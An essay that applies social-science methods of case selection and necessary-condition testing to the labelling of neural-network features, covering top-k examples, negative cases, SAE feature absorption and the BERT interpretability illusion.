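Comparative studies often have only a handful of cases, so Dion asked how many it takes to establish a necessary condition. He compared two hypotheses. Under the first, X is present in every case of Y. Under the rival hypothesis, X is present in a fraction r of them. If p is the initial probability of the first hypothesis, and X turns up in all of n randomly chosen cases of Y, Bayes' rule gives

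P(X is necessary | n matches) = p / (p + (1 − p)rⁿ)

Starting from even odds, with r = 0.5, one matching case raises the probability from 50% to 67%. Four raise it to 94% and five to 97%. A single case of Y without X reduces it to zero.

The answer depends heavily on r. For r = 0.9, the formula requires 28 matching cases to reach 95%, although the table in the Portuguese translation lists 29. The figures below come from the formula, again assuming even odds. The last column is for ten examples, the usual number in a top-k set.

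| Rival rate r | Matches needed for 95% | Probability after ten matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 28 | 74% |
| 0.95 | 58 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 293 | 53% |

One rival hypothesis is that the component has nothing to do with the concept, in which case r is the concept's frequency in the corpus. If 2% of passages are about scams, a single match raises the probability of a strict requirement from 50% to 98%, so ten matches leave no real doubt that the component and the concept are related. A more serious rival is that the component usually responds to scams but sometimes responds strongly to something else. The invented component in the first section, for example, had a precision of 90%. Against that rival, ten matches out of ten raise the probability of a strict requirement only from 50% to 74%.

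One can also treat every precision from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, without choosing a specific rival hypothesis. After ten matches out of ten, there is a 95% probability that the true precision is above 76%. This is good evidence that most inputs at that level of activation contain the concept, but weak evidence that all of them do.

"At that level" matters because Dion's calculation assumes a random sample of the cases where Y occurred, and the ten strongest passages are not a random sample of everything that activates a component. But if the passages in the corpus are independent draws from some larger body of text, the top ten are equivalent to a random sample of all the text that would score higher than the eleventh passage. The calculation then applies to a narrower claim, that activation above the eleventh passage's level requires the concept. It does not support the same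 claim about weaker activations, where labels often stop fitting.

Other methodologists reject Dion's view that only cases of Y are relevant. Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argues that every case in a carefully defined population helps test a necessary condition, and that sampling all of them is more efficient. In their reply, *Watching Your Posterior*, Braumoeller and Goertz (2002) call this a fundamental critique of Dion's procedure and their own.

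Seawright's principle is easy to accept for a component. If strong activation requires the concept, passages without it should never activate the component strongly, so each one that doesn't is evidence, though possibly very weak, that the concept is required. In the scam example, only 5 of the 9,800 passages without the concept activate the component strongly. Ruling out that rival with 95% confidence would take about 5,770 randomly chosen passages without the concept, none of them strongly activating. By Dion's formula, 28 strongly activating passages would be enough. Choosing on the outcome takes far fewer passages here because strong activation is so rare.

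Neither calculation gives recall, or how often the concept produces strong activation. That depends on two more numbers:

recall = precision × (frequency of strong activation / frequency of the concept)

Comparing how often a component activates strongly with how common a concept is can rule out the claim that the concept reliably activates the component, without examining any negative cases. The pipeline has already recorded the first frequency, but someone has to estimate the second separately. In the scam example, there are four times as many scam passages as strong activations, so recall could not exceed 25% even with perfect precision.

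### What weakens even the first claim

Most labels rest on reasoning that John Stuart Mill described in 1843 and called the method of agreement. If several instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause or the effect of the phenomenon. The method rules out any circumstance that some of the instances lack.

Some labelling prompts follow this method closely. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) uses one prompt to label neurons, SAE features and directions in a small trained add-on to a model. Given this prompt, a language model explains the examples and then grades how interpretable the component is. The better grades require all the examples to fit the explanation the model has just written from them. The model is also told that a feature should have a single clear explanation.

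Sekhon explains that Mill's method works only if the phenomenon has one possible cause, chance plays no part and there are no measurement errors. Networks largely meet the second condition and partly meet the third, since activations are exact but judgements about concepts are not, but they often fail the first. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. If a neuron responds to both snow and dogs, neither is necessary for it to activate. Mill's method would discard both if the examples included some of each, but if the top-k examples happened to contain only snow, snow would look necessary.

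Mill also required the instances to have only one circumstance in common, and any ten passages of English prose share many. Dion points out that every presidential election follows a graduation ceremony, but elections don't require graduations. Comparing election years with other years would expose this mistake, since graduations happen in both. However, it would also lead us to reject oxygen as a necessary condition, though elections require it, and to accept election-night television, which they don't require. Dion concludes that varying the outcome doesn't solve the problem of spurious conditions.

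For components, common properties are a problem because they make r large. A property found in 99% of a corpus will appear in all ten of the top passages about 90% of the time, even if it has no effect on the component. Few labellers would write "English text", but they might write "formal writing" or "descriptive passages", and either could be common enough that ten matches would be weak evidence. A labeller who knew how often each property occurs in the corpus could discount these matches.

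Near-duplicates reduce n instead. If ten passages amount to only four independent ones, the probability that the property is strictly required falls from 74% to 60% when the rival rate is 0.9. Duplicates also share boilerplate, formatting and subject, so the labeller has more accidental similarities to choose from. Dion recommends comparing cases that have the same outcome but differ in as many other ways as possible. Here, that would mean taking strongly activating passages from different websites and kinds of text, even if some rank below tenth.

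Dion's formula also assumes that the researcher chose X before looking at the cases, but labellers choose it afterwards, and people can find patterns even in random sentences. Suppose a labeller could choose among 1,000 unrelated properties, each present in half of all passages. On average, about one of them would appear in all ten examples by chance. If only one of the 1,000 is required, each starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of even odds, and ten matches raise it to about 51% instead of 99.9%. The problem is much smaller for rare properties. If each occurred in only 10% of passages, a chance match on all ten examples would be so unlikely that searching through 1,000 properties would hardly matter.

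This gives specific labels an advantage over vague ones, as long as the labeller doesn't broaden them to fit every example. Dion describes the same problem in political science, where one researcher notices something unusual that several cases share, and a later one innocently defines it so broadly that every case fits. Similarly, if nine passages are about phishing emails and one isn't, a labeller can change the label to "online deception" and report a perfect match.

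A simple safeguard is to write the label from some of the strong examples and test it on others. Templeton and colleagues do something similar when they use one model to write an explanation of a component and then predict held-out activations from that explanation.

Fresh examples won't help when several labels fit all the passages that strongly activate a feature equally well. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write better labels, describes a feature that an existing method had labelled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the first label was probably true of every top example and would have been true of any number of further ones.

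If strong activation requires "Hates", it also requires a third-person singular verb, a verb and a word. Every broader description of a necessary condition is also necessary, so a broader label always does at least as well on this test as a narrower one, even when it is too broad to be informative. To choose between the candidates, we need to know whether each property is enough to activate the feature. Comparing frequencies would have given us reason to doubt the "third-person singular verb" label, because these verbs are very common in English and most SAE features activate on only a tiny share of text.

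The same paper describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts generated from that label did not activate the feature at all. The new label named the programming language Dart and terms such as "package:flutter", and texts generated from it activated the feature strongly. Both cases were chosen to show the paper's method at its best, so they don't indicate how often labels fail in this way.

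One label can also fit several features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that an SAE has a fixed number of features and no limit on how similar they can be, so features that each make sense individually may not be clearly distinct. If two features both have top examples about coffee, the label "coffee" may be right for both without explaining why they activate on different inputs.

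### Top examples as a source of hypotheses

Researchers should still look at top examples, because choosing by activation is the only practical way to get a first idea of what a new SAE feature does. The feature comes with no hypothesis to test, and random text is a poor place to look for one. If a feature activates on 0.01% of contexts, a random sample of 10,000 contexts would include about one of them.

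Even King and colleagues accept this use. They call the method of agreement "not a bad first attempt" in Porter's case because it gave him hypotheses about competitive advantage, though he couldn't evaluate them without a comparison group. They also discuss how the US Centers for Disease Control investigates cancer clusters. Investigators start with people who have the same disease and look for a possible cause in their surroundings. King and colleagues consider this reasonable because there is plenty of data on normal levels of exposure. Most of these investigations are negative or inconclusive. If one finds a suspect chemical not previously linked to cancer, the agency usually commissions a second study that chooses its subjects by exposure.

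Labelling a component closely parallels this. The top-k set is like the cluster, and the label is like the suspected cause. The concept's frequency in ordinary text is like the exposure data, and testing new inputs chosen by whether they contain the concept is like the second study. A pipeline that stops after writing the label skips both checks.

Collier and Mahoney defend these designs more strongly. They think that dismissing studies in which the outcome doesn't vary by citing the statistical work on selection bias is misleading, because such studies don't estimate how two variables change together. They see three legitimate uses for such studies. The method of agreement can eliminate candidate causes, though it is much weaker than regression. Close study of a few cases can turn up new information and explanations. Researchers can also ask what would have happened if a supposed cause had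 been absent. Historians have to imagine the answer, but interpretability researchers can often test it by editing the passage and running the model again.

When researchers know little about an outcome, Collier and Mahoney think that studying one or two cases closely may teach them more than a broad comparison would. But researchers who leave out contrasting cases give up a lot of analytic leverage, so the two generally recommend including some contrast, even if only as a secondary comparison. For a labeller, that contrast could be just a few passages about scams that didn't activate the component.

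A good hypothesis can need much more evidence before it becomes an established result. Sekhon gives the example of Lawrence Craven, a general practitioner who noticed in 1948 that none of the 400 men to whom he had prescribed aspirin had suffered a heart attack. All of his cases had the same treatment and the same outcome. Craven's idea turned out to be good, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not approve aspirin for reducing the risk of heart attack until 1985, and approval required a large randomised experiment.

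## Which non-activating inputs are worth checking

Craven's idea about aspirin held up when researchers compared treated patients with untreated ones. A popular explanation of economic growth did much worse when Barbara Geddes added a comparison group in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), which also checked Skocpol's theory against Latin America.

Scholars trying to explain why some developing countries had grown so quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments repressed or controlled organised labour during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that controlling labour helps growth, and proposed reasons such as attracting foreign investors or keeping skilled workers' wages low for exporters.

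Geddes tested this on Taiwan and all the developing countries in the World Bank's data, with four exclusions. She left out Communist countries because the theory applies only to capitalist or mixed economies. She also left out rich oil exporters, countries with fewer than a million people, and countries that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war, because these characteristics could greatly affect growth for other reasons. The outcome was growth in GNP per head from 1960 to 1982. No standard measure of labour repression existed, so she scored each country from US government reports on human rights:

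- **1:** Unions are free, strikes are legal and fairly common, and labour takes part in politics (India, Jamaica, Venezuela).
- **2:** Unions are free, but strikes are restricted or rare, or violence limits workers' rights (Colombia, Zimbabwe, Malaysia).
- **3:** Unions have ties to the government or ruling party, strikes face heavy regulation, and violence is moderate at most (South Korea, Brazil, Pakistan).
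- **4:** Unions are illegal or fully controlled, strikes are almost impossible, or violence is very severe (Syria, Benin, Chile from 1973 to 1979).

The answer depended on which countries she included.

| Countries | Relationship between repression and growth |
|---|---|
| The five usually studied | None visible; all five score fairly high on both |
| East Asia | Positive, r² = 0.56 |
| Broad sample of developing countries | Slightly negative, r² = 0.07 |
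| Those at least as advanced as South Korea | No linear relationship, r² = 0.01 |

The East Asian result is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because choosing that region comes close to choosing countries for their growth. Growth there averaged 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. In the broad sample, slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

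Geddes writes that comparing two variables can't refute the theory, because a relationship might appear after controlling for other causes. The more advanced countries may also follow a curve, in which moderate repression helps growth and extreme repression hurts it, but the curve weakens a lot when she adds a few more countries.

She advises drawing cases at random when a population is too large to study in full. That works well for labour repression, which is common enough that a random slow-growing country has a good chance of testing the theory. Most concepts in labels are much rarer. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 passages in a corpus are legal contracts. Twenty random passages will include no contract about 82% of the time, and more often if the researcher draws only from passages on which the component does not activate.

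### Ravens and revolutions

Negative cases are almost unlimited. Neither the United States in 1900 nor Canada in 1890 had a social revolution, and Skocpol considered neither. Few people would fault her for leaving them out, but the reason is surprisingly hard to state.

Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, traces the difficulty to the ravens paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe supports the second statement just as a black raven supports the first, so the shoe should also be evidence that all ravens are black, although hardly anyone would look at shoes to learn the color of ravens.

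The same puzzle applies to labels. If the claim is that every contract activates a certain component, then contracts correspond to ravens, activating the component corresponds to being black, and a football passage that doesn't activate it corresponds to a white shoe.

Bayesians usually answer that the shoe is evidence, but very weak evidence. Suppose that in the corpus with 100 contracts, either all the contracts activate the component or only half do, and nothing else activates it. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then by Dion's formula, five randomly chosen contracts that all activate the component are enough to make the first hypothesis 95% probable. A researcher could instead draw from the passages that don't activate the component and check that none is a contract. But if only half the contracts activate it, just 50 of those 9,950 passages are contracts, so reaching the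 same confidence takes nearly 600 draws.

Seawright's argument about necessary conditions, that every case in the population is relevant, therefore has some merit. Clarke (2002), in *The Reverend and the Ravens*, objects that the argument is Bayesian but needs an assumption that no Bayesian would make. Whoever is right, someone has to judge whether each passage contains the concept, and that effort is better spent on passages that could change the conclusion.

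Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, propose a stricter rule. Researchers should include a negative case only if the outcome was possible there. Two further rules put this into practice:

- **Inclusion:** a case is relevant if at least one explanatory variable has a value that favours the outcome.
- **Exclusion:** a case is irrelevant if any variable has a value known to prevent the outcome. This rule takes priority over the first.

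Skocpol's own choices fit the rule of inclusion because each country had part of what her theory required. Prussia around 1800 and Japan in the late nineteenth century faced military threats at least as severe as France's, but their upper classes had no independent economic base from which to obstruct reform. In England during the Civil War and Prussia in 1848, the elite split, but peasant villages had too little autonomy to take advantage of the split. Skocpol's article on the same revolutions, *France, Russia, China*, describes a method of contrasting positive cases with negative ones that are otherwise as similar as possible.

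The principle is harder to apply when variables come in degrees. Mahoney and Goertz advise choosing a cutoff for each variable, often above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowering it if it would exclude too many cases. An appendix also titled *Negative Case Selection*, from a book on state intervention and economic nationalism, calls any such cutoff subjective. Setting the cutoff at each variable's median, and then at its average, excluded only a negligible number of cases. The study finally used four cases chosen at random from those most likely to have had the outcome. Contracts raise the same difficulty, since a passage may be a contract, quote one or mention one in passing.

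Irrelevant cases can make the relationship between a component and a concept look stronger, although the appendix also argues that they do little harm because they can only make a real relationship look weaker. In the online scams example from the first section, the component activated strongly on 45 of the 200 scam passages and on 5 of the 9,800 others. The correlation between concept and strong activation is 0.45 across the whole corpus, but it falls to 0.30 if we keep only 195 of the 9,795 passages that have neither. Accuracy is even more misleading, because the component's response matches the label on 98.4% of passages, but a component that never activated would match it on 98%.

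Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither formula uses the passages that lack both the concept and strong activation. Some of these passages are still worth checking, though, because they are among the best evidence for choosing between two labels.

### Choosing inputs on which labels disagree

For a component, "the outcome was possible" can mean that some plausible label predicts activation. A non-activating input is then a strong test if it contains the concept, because the current label predicts activation. An input that contains something close to the concept is also a strong test, because a rival label predicts activation. A random non-activating input is usually a weak test, because every label under consideration predicts that the component won't activate.

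Suppose the ten passages that activate a component most strongly all come from commercial contracts, with numbered clauses and plenty of legal jargon, and a language model has labelled the component "legal contracts". The following passages would test that label.

| Passage | If the component is silent | If it activates |
|---|---|---|
| **Random:** a football report | Almost nothing learned, because every candidate label predicts this | The label misses a whole subject |
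| **Neighbour:** a criminal court judgment | Legal language alone isn't enough | "Legal text" may be a better label |
| **Neighbour:** assembly instructions in numbered steps | Numbered layout alone isn't enough | The layout may explain the top examples |
| **Neighbour:** a news story about a contract dispute | The subject alone isn't enough | The component may follow the subject rather than the kind of document |
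| **Contains the concept:** a tenancy agreement in plain English | The label may be too broad, or another feature may represent tenancy agreements | Legal jargon isn't required |
| **Contains the concept:** a commercial contract with no indemnity clause | The component may require that clause | The clause isn't required |

The component does not activate on the court judgment. That is correct if the label is "legal contracts" but a failure if the label is "legal text", so checking the judgment helps to choose between the two labels. Checking the football report does not, because the component should be inactive on it under either label.

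Researchers should choose these passages by content and only then look at the activations. Someone who starts from passages that don't activate the component and finds 50 contracts among them learns that the component misses some contracts, but not whether it misses 50 out of 60 or 50 out of 5,000. If they instead choose 20 contracts by content and find that 12 activate the component, they get a rough estimate of recall, 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%.

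Many language models process text from left to right, so the activation at a word depends only on that word and the words before it. If the first sign of a contract comes halfway through a passage, the component's failure to activate in the first half isn't evidence against a label about contracts, because the component had no information about the contract at that point.

The main weakness of choosing cases this way is that it depends on having the right candidate labels. If the component responds to dates written out in full, and nobody thinks of this, the table above contains no passage chosen to test it. Contracts often include such dates, so the label could pass several of the tests by coincidence. Random passages therefore still have some value, particularly if the researcher includes those that activate the component as well as those that don't. They might show that the component activates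 on a history book, which no one would have thought to check.

A well-chosen silent case can also help explain the positive cases. Mikkelsen gives an example from research on social pacts, in which governments, unions and employers agree on economic reforms. An earlier study had explained why some European Union countries relied on pacts in the 1990s, and Italy's history fitted that explanation well. Italy had a weak government, an economy that didn't meet the criteria for monetary union, and unions centralised enough to carry out a pact but not to make the adjustment alone.

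Sweden had economic problems too, and its governments tried to negotiate pacts but failed. Swedish employers no longer believed that central bargaining would restrain wages. Mikkelsen takes this to suggest that the original explanation left out a condition that had also mattered in Italy, which was that both sides agreed enough about how the economy worked. This condition would have been easy to overlook in a study of Italy alone.

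A labeller can overlook a condition for the same reason. If all ten top passages contain the word "hereinafter", the labeller may take it for an ordinary part of contract language. A tenancy agreement that lacks the word and does not activate the component gives the labeller a reason to check whether the word matters.

Mikkelsen doesn't think researchers need negative cases to learn about causes, but he points out that a mechanism sufficient for an outcome can't be at work in a case where the outcome is absent. This applies especially well to a neural network, where chance can't explain why a component doesn't activate. So if a passage contains everything in the label's explanation and the component doesn't activate, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

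### Random and similar negatives in labelling

A pipeline can show negative cases to the labeller to help it avoid properties that are also common elsewhere, or use them afterwards to test the label. Random passages are easy to obtain for both purposes.

At the labelling stage, random passages mainly help rule out very common properties as explanations. Some of the pipelines in the first section show the labeller ten random phrases that don't activate the feature. If half of all text is formal writing, and formality has no effect on the feature, at least one of the ten phrases will almost certainly be formal, so the labeller can see that formality isn't enough to activate the feature. The chance of including at least one such phrase is 89% for a property found in 20% of text, but only about 10% for one found in 1% of text, such as being a contract. Random phrases can rule out "formal writing",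 but they will rarely help a labeller decide between "contracts" and "indemnity clauses".

The testing stage has the same limitation. In EleutherAI's detection test, a language model reads a feature's label and a mixture of passages, and tries to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The mixture for each feature includes 50 activating passages from across the range of activation and 20 random passages that don't activate it. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two groups.

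Suppose a feature activates only on indemnity clauses in contracts, its label is "legal contracts", and the model always judges correctly whether a passage fits the label. All 50 activating passages are contracts, so the model gets them right. If 1% of the non-activating text consists of contracts, the 20 random passages include 0.2 contracts on average, and the average score is 99.5%. If the tester replaces the random passages with 20 contracts that have no indemnity clause, the model gets all of them wrong and the score falls to 50%, no better than guessing. With ten passages of each kind, the score is about 75%, even though the label and the feature haven't changed.

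EleutherAI noted this problem in 2024, saying that random counterexamples give only a weak signal of whether a label is precise enough. It expected the problem to grow as larger dictionaries produced rarer and more specific features. It tried taking counterexamples from neighbouring features instead, which it found by comparing the features' directions in the SAE's decoder. For example, passages that activate a feature for employment contracts could be used to test a feature labelled "commercial contracts".

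The paper put the results in an appendix because the method did not fully account for neighbouring features that activate together. A passage that activates both the neighbour and the tested feature is not a negative case. A tester can remove these passages by checking the activations, but the rest are not a fair sample of similar text, because they were selected for activating the neighbour and not the tested feature. A poor score on them shows that the label fails on some hard cases, but not how common those cases are.

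Other methods could find similar text without relying on the SAE. EleutherAI suggests searching for text whose embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, is close to the label's. It also considers asking a language model to write passages that almost contain the concept, but notes that models weren't consistently good at this.

A harder test also needs a more capable model to apply it. In another of EleutherAI's tests, called fuzzing, a model sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether those words activated the feature. The model recognised almost none of the wrong marks, even though they were on randomly chosen words. EleutherAI suspects that the task was too difficult. A low score on similar negatives could mean either that the label is too broad or that the model can't tell an indemnity clause from a warranty. People could check a sample of the answers to find out which.

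For most purposes, it is best to test on both kinds of passage and report the scores separately. Random negatives show whether the label would cause many false alarms in ordinary text, where contracts are rare, while similar negatives show whether it correctly describes the boundary between activating and non-activating passages. A combined score would depend on how many of each the tester happened to include.

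### Asking what activated instead

Ragin (2023), in *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, would object to treating non-activating inputs as one category. People who voted Republican share a fairly specific behavior, while those who didn't may have voted Democratic, chosen a third party, spoiled their ballot or stayed at home. Ragin thinks that conventional statistics gives such a mixed group too much influence. In a standard regression with a yes-or-no outcome, swapping "yes" and "no" changes the signs of the coefficients but not their size, as if the two groups were equally well defined.

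Ragin defends analytic induction, a method that looks for conditions shared by the cases where an outcome occurred. A researcher using it treats each negative case as a positive case of some other outcome and asks, "What happened instead?" In one invented example, a researcher finds that countries with electoral fraud share four conditions: an unpopular government, politics based on patronage, a leader who dominates the military, and a viable opposition. Some other countries have all four but no fraud. In some, popular uprisings replaced the government. In others, international supervisors prevented the fraud, or the government cancelled the election and imposed martial law. Ragin would study each outcome separately.

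This can make it too easy to protect a hypothesis. Critics of analytic induction have long complained that it neglects cases where the conditions were present but the outcome didn't occur. Ragin accepts that such cases matter, and that fair elections in a country with all four conditions would seem to prove the critics right, but he thinks a researcher would very likely find some decisive difference. He may be right, but someone defending the label "legal contracts" could also find a difference between any contract that doesn't activate the component and the ones that do. The researcher should therefore count the failures before explaining them, and keep them in the estimate of recall even if the explanation is convincing.

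Ragin's question is still worth asking about an SAE, and researchers can answer it unusually directly. When a feature doesn't activate on a contract, they can list the features that do. Sometimes a more specific feature activates in its place.

### How a general feature loses some of its cases

Researchers call this feature absorption. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S. It activates on most such words but not on "short" or "small", because features specific to those words also encode the first letter. An accurate label would be "starts with S, except for short and small".

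Absorption leaves a feature that seems general but has arbitrary exceptions. In feature splitting, by contrast, a broad concept such as mathematics breaks up into separate features for algebra, geometry and so on. If the split is clean, a simple label may still fit each feature.

A "starts with S" feature can fail to activate on "short" because SAE training rewards using few features for each input. Suppose the model's activation on "short" consists of 3 units in the direction for "starts with S" and 4 units in a perpendicular direction for the rest of the word's meaning. An SAE could represent it with two features, whose activations add up to 7, or with a single feature along the combined direction, whose activation would be only 5 by Pythagoras's theorem. If "short" always contains the two parts in the same ratio, both versions reproduce the original exactly. The single feature is then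 favoured whether training penalises the sum of the activations or limits how many features can be active, so the "starts with S" feature ends up at zero.

Jin and colleagues show that this holds more generally under both kinds of training. The rewards apply to each input separately, so nothing pushes the SAE to represent the first letter the same way for "short" as for "sample".

Absorption can noticeably lower a feature's recall. Jin and colleagues cite work by Chanin and colleagues (2024) in which a general feature was present on 25% of inputs and a more specific one on 5%. If the specific feature occurs only alongside the general one and absorbs it completely, the general feature fails to activate on a fifth of the inputs where it should. Its recall would then be at most 80%, even if the label described the concept perfectly, and several such specific features would lower it further.

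Absorption is widespread. Jin and colleagues report that the 2024 work found it in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models. In their own SAEs with 65,536 features, they examined 4,555 pairs of general and absorbing features on a test set of 4 million tokens. Neither figure measures the share of inputs that a typical feature loses, which depends on how common the absorbing features are and how much of the concept they absorb.

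A feature's top examples can't reveal absorption, because the feature is weak or inactive on the inputs that another feature has absorbed. If a feature for tenancy agreements has absorbed part of the "legal contracts" feature, the strongest examples for "legal contracts" will be other kinds of contracts. A random sample of passages that don't activate the feature is unlikely to include a tenancy agreement. Finding the gap requires checking different kinds of contracts, whether or not they activate the feature.

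The model may still recognise a tenancy agreement as a contract despite the gap. In the earlier example, the model's activation on "short" still contains the S direction, and only the SAE's description of it has changed. The absorbing feature should therefore point partly in the same direction as the general one. Their cosine similarity in that example is 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

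When a feature is silent on an input that contains the labeled concept, the other features active on that input can help explain why. If one of them has a similar decoder direction and its examples are a special case of the same concept, absorption is a likely explanation. If there is no such feature, the label is more likely to be too broad. This check isn't conclusive, since features for related concepts may have similar directions for other reasons. In either case, the label wrongly predicts when the feature activates, but a label that is too broad needs rewriting, while a feature with absorbed cases may need to be interpreted together with the features that absorbed them.

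### Training SAEs with fewer gaps

Several groups have tried to reduce absorption by changing how SAEs learn. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested sets of features, each of which has to approximate the input by itself, so that general features remain useful. Jin and colleagues say this makes the overall reconstruction less accurate. OrtSAE penalises features whose decoder directions are too similar. Jin and colleagues consider this indirect, because absorption concerns when features activate.

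The paper's own method, C²R, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For each feature, it squares the activations, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. An invented batch of 100 words starting with S shows how this changes the incentive. Ninety of the words have 3 units in the S direction and nothing else of interest. The other ten are all "short", with 3 units in the S direction and 4 in the other direction.

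| | Two separate features | "Short" fully absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 340 | 320 |
| Batch penalty | 42.6 | 44.3 |

The usual penalty favours absorption, while the batch penalty favours keeping the features separate. To avoid merging unrelated concepts, C²R compares each feature only with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and gives less weight to less similar pairs.

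But the batch penalty isn't lowest when absorption is zero. In this example, it reaches its minimum of 42.2 when about 31% of the S information in "short" has moved to the specific feature. The general formula for that share is

1 / (1 + √(A/C))

where A is the sum of the general feature's squared activations on inputs without the specific concept, and C is the sum of the squares of what only the specific concept contributes. Above this share, the penalty pushes absorption down. Below it, the penalty pushes absorption up. Jin and colleagues report a median A/C of about 82 in their SAEs, which puts the minimum at about 10%. They also found that absorption was strong enough for the penalty to reduce it in 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs. In the others, they say, absorption was slight.

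C²R reportedly reduces both splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse, but it works during training, so it can't fill the gaps in dictionaries that researchers have already released and labelled. Partial absorption matters less than complete absorption because the general feature stays active on the special cases, though more weakly. But those cases would still be unlikely to appear among the feature's ten strongest examples.

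## How the label depends on the texts or images searched

Precision, recall and the frequency of a concept depend on the collection of text used to measure them. Suppose a "legal contracts" feature doesn't activate on tenancy agreements because another feature activates on them instead. It could still have high recall on a corpus of commercial contracts, but its recall on a letting agent's files would be poor. The examples should come from the comparison population, which is the full set of cases that a claim covers. A label like "legal contracts" doesn't specify a population, so most readers will assume that it holds for any text, even if the pipeline searched only one kind.

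### Strong activation compared with what

Collier and Mahoney address this problem with Alan Garfinkel's idea of a "contrast space", the set of alternatives that makes an outcome worth explaining. Someone who asks why certain countries grow quickly contrasts them with countries that grow slowly, so the comparison has to include slow growers. Scholars with different contrasts in mind may disagree about whether a study has selected on the outcome.

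One such dispute concerned deterrence, the use of threats to stop another country from attacking. In 1974 Alexander George and Richard Smoke published a large set of case studies of American deterrence. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected in 1989 that "the reader rarely encounters anything but deterrence failures". George and Smoke replied that they were trying to explain why deterrence fails in different ways, not comparing failures with successes. Some attackers present the defender with a fait accompli, some try a limited probe, and others apply controlled pressure. George and Smoke attributed these differences to factors such as how risky the attacker thought the move was and how committed it thought the defender was.

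Collier and Mahoney think each side had a reasonable approach to its own question. Achen and Snidal were interested in a general theory of deterrence, so they needed successes as well as failures. George and Smoke were interested in complications that might not arise across the full set of cases. But at a couple of points, they also argued that their cases showed the theory's assumptions were wrong. That claim needed the broader comparison, because a study of extreme cases would probably turn up complicated causes even if the theory were right.

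A researcher who ranks Quora questions by a neuron's activation can learn why some of them activate it more than others. Because every sentence in the corpus is a question, the comparison can't show whether being a question affects activation. It also provides no evidence about how the neuron responds to novels. A researcher who then calls the component a "song titles" neuron, without mentioning Quora, has switched to a different research question in the same way as George and Smoke.

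### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. They read the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its final layer, one corpus at a time. The top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset described events and began with a date. In those from online novels, characters pulled a document out of a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Any one of these sets, read on its own, would have suggested a clear label.

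To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four corpora, the three above and a random sample of Wikipedia. BERT adds a marker to the start of each sentence, and they summarized each sentence with the 768 numbers, called neurons, that the final layer holds for that marker. They also created random directions, which combine all 768 numbers using random weights.

Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were those that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction, or a random selection. Two people read each set.

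| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found patterns in few of the sets of random sentences (last row), so the top sentences do tend to resemble one another. But they found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, so this resemblance is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. With so few sets, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 6% to 31% for random sentences. The comparison could therefore have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

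The patterns also changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. But this average may come from very few neurons. The published counts include only five neuron sets from Quora, so if each set appears once in those counts, the annotators could have examined at most five neurons in all four corpora.

### Why random directions looked meaningful

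Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from using the 768 numbers that represent the sentence in BERT. The strongest Quora sentences for a neuron therefore come from a different region of BERT's space than the strongest Wikipedia sentences, and needn't resemble them.

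Some of the apparent differences between corpora may also be differences in activation strength, as with the ResNet neuron that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs. When the researchers compared corpora in pairs across all neurons, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped 38% of the time. In the other 62% of comparisons, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than all ten from the other.

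The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction will often be neighbours, and so share a subject even if the direction has no meaning. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. On a scale where 1 means the two distributions are identical, directions with a pattern scored 0.026 on average and those without one scored 0.010. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are so low that clustering may account for only part of the effect.

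Some directions have the same meaning across corpora. For 915 common words and all 768 neurons, the researchers divided sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent across the bands. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.6% of pairs, the word's frequency moved steadily in the same direction in all four corpora, far more than chance would produce in four corpora at once. So BERT has some "global" concept directions, but many more that hold only within one dataset, and a top-ten list from one corpus isn't enough to tell them apart.

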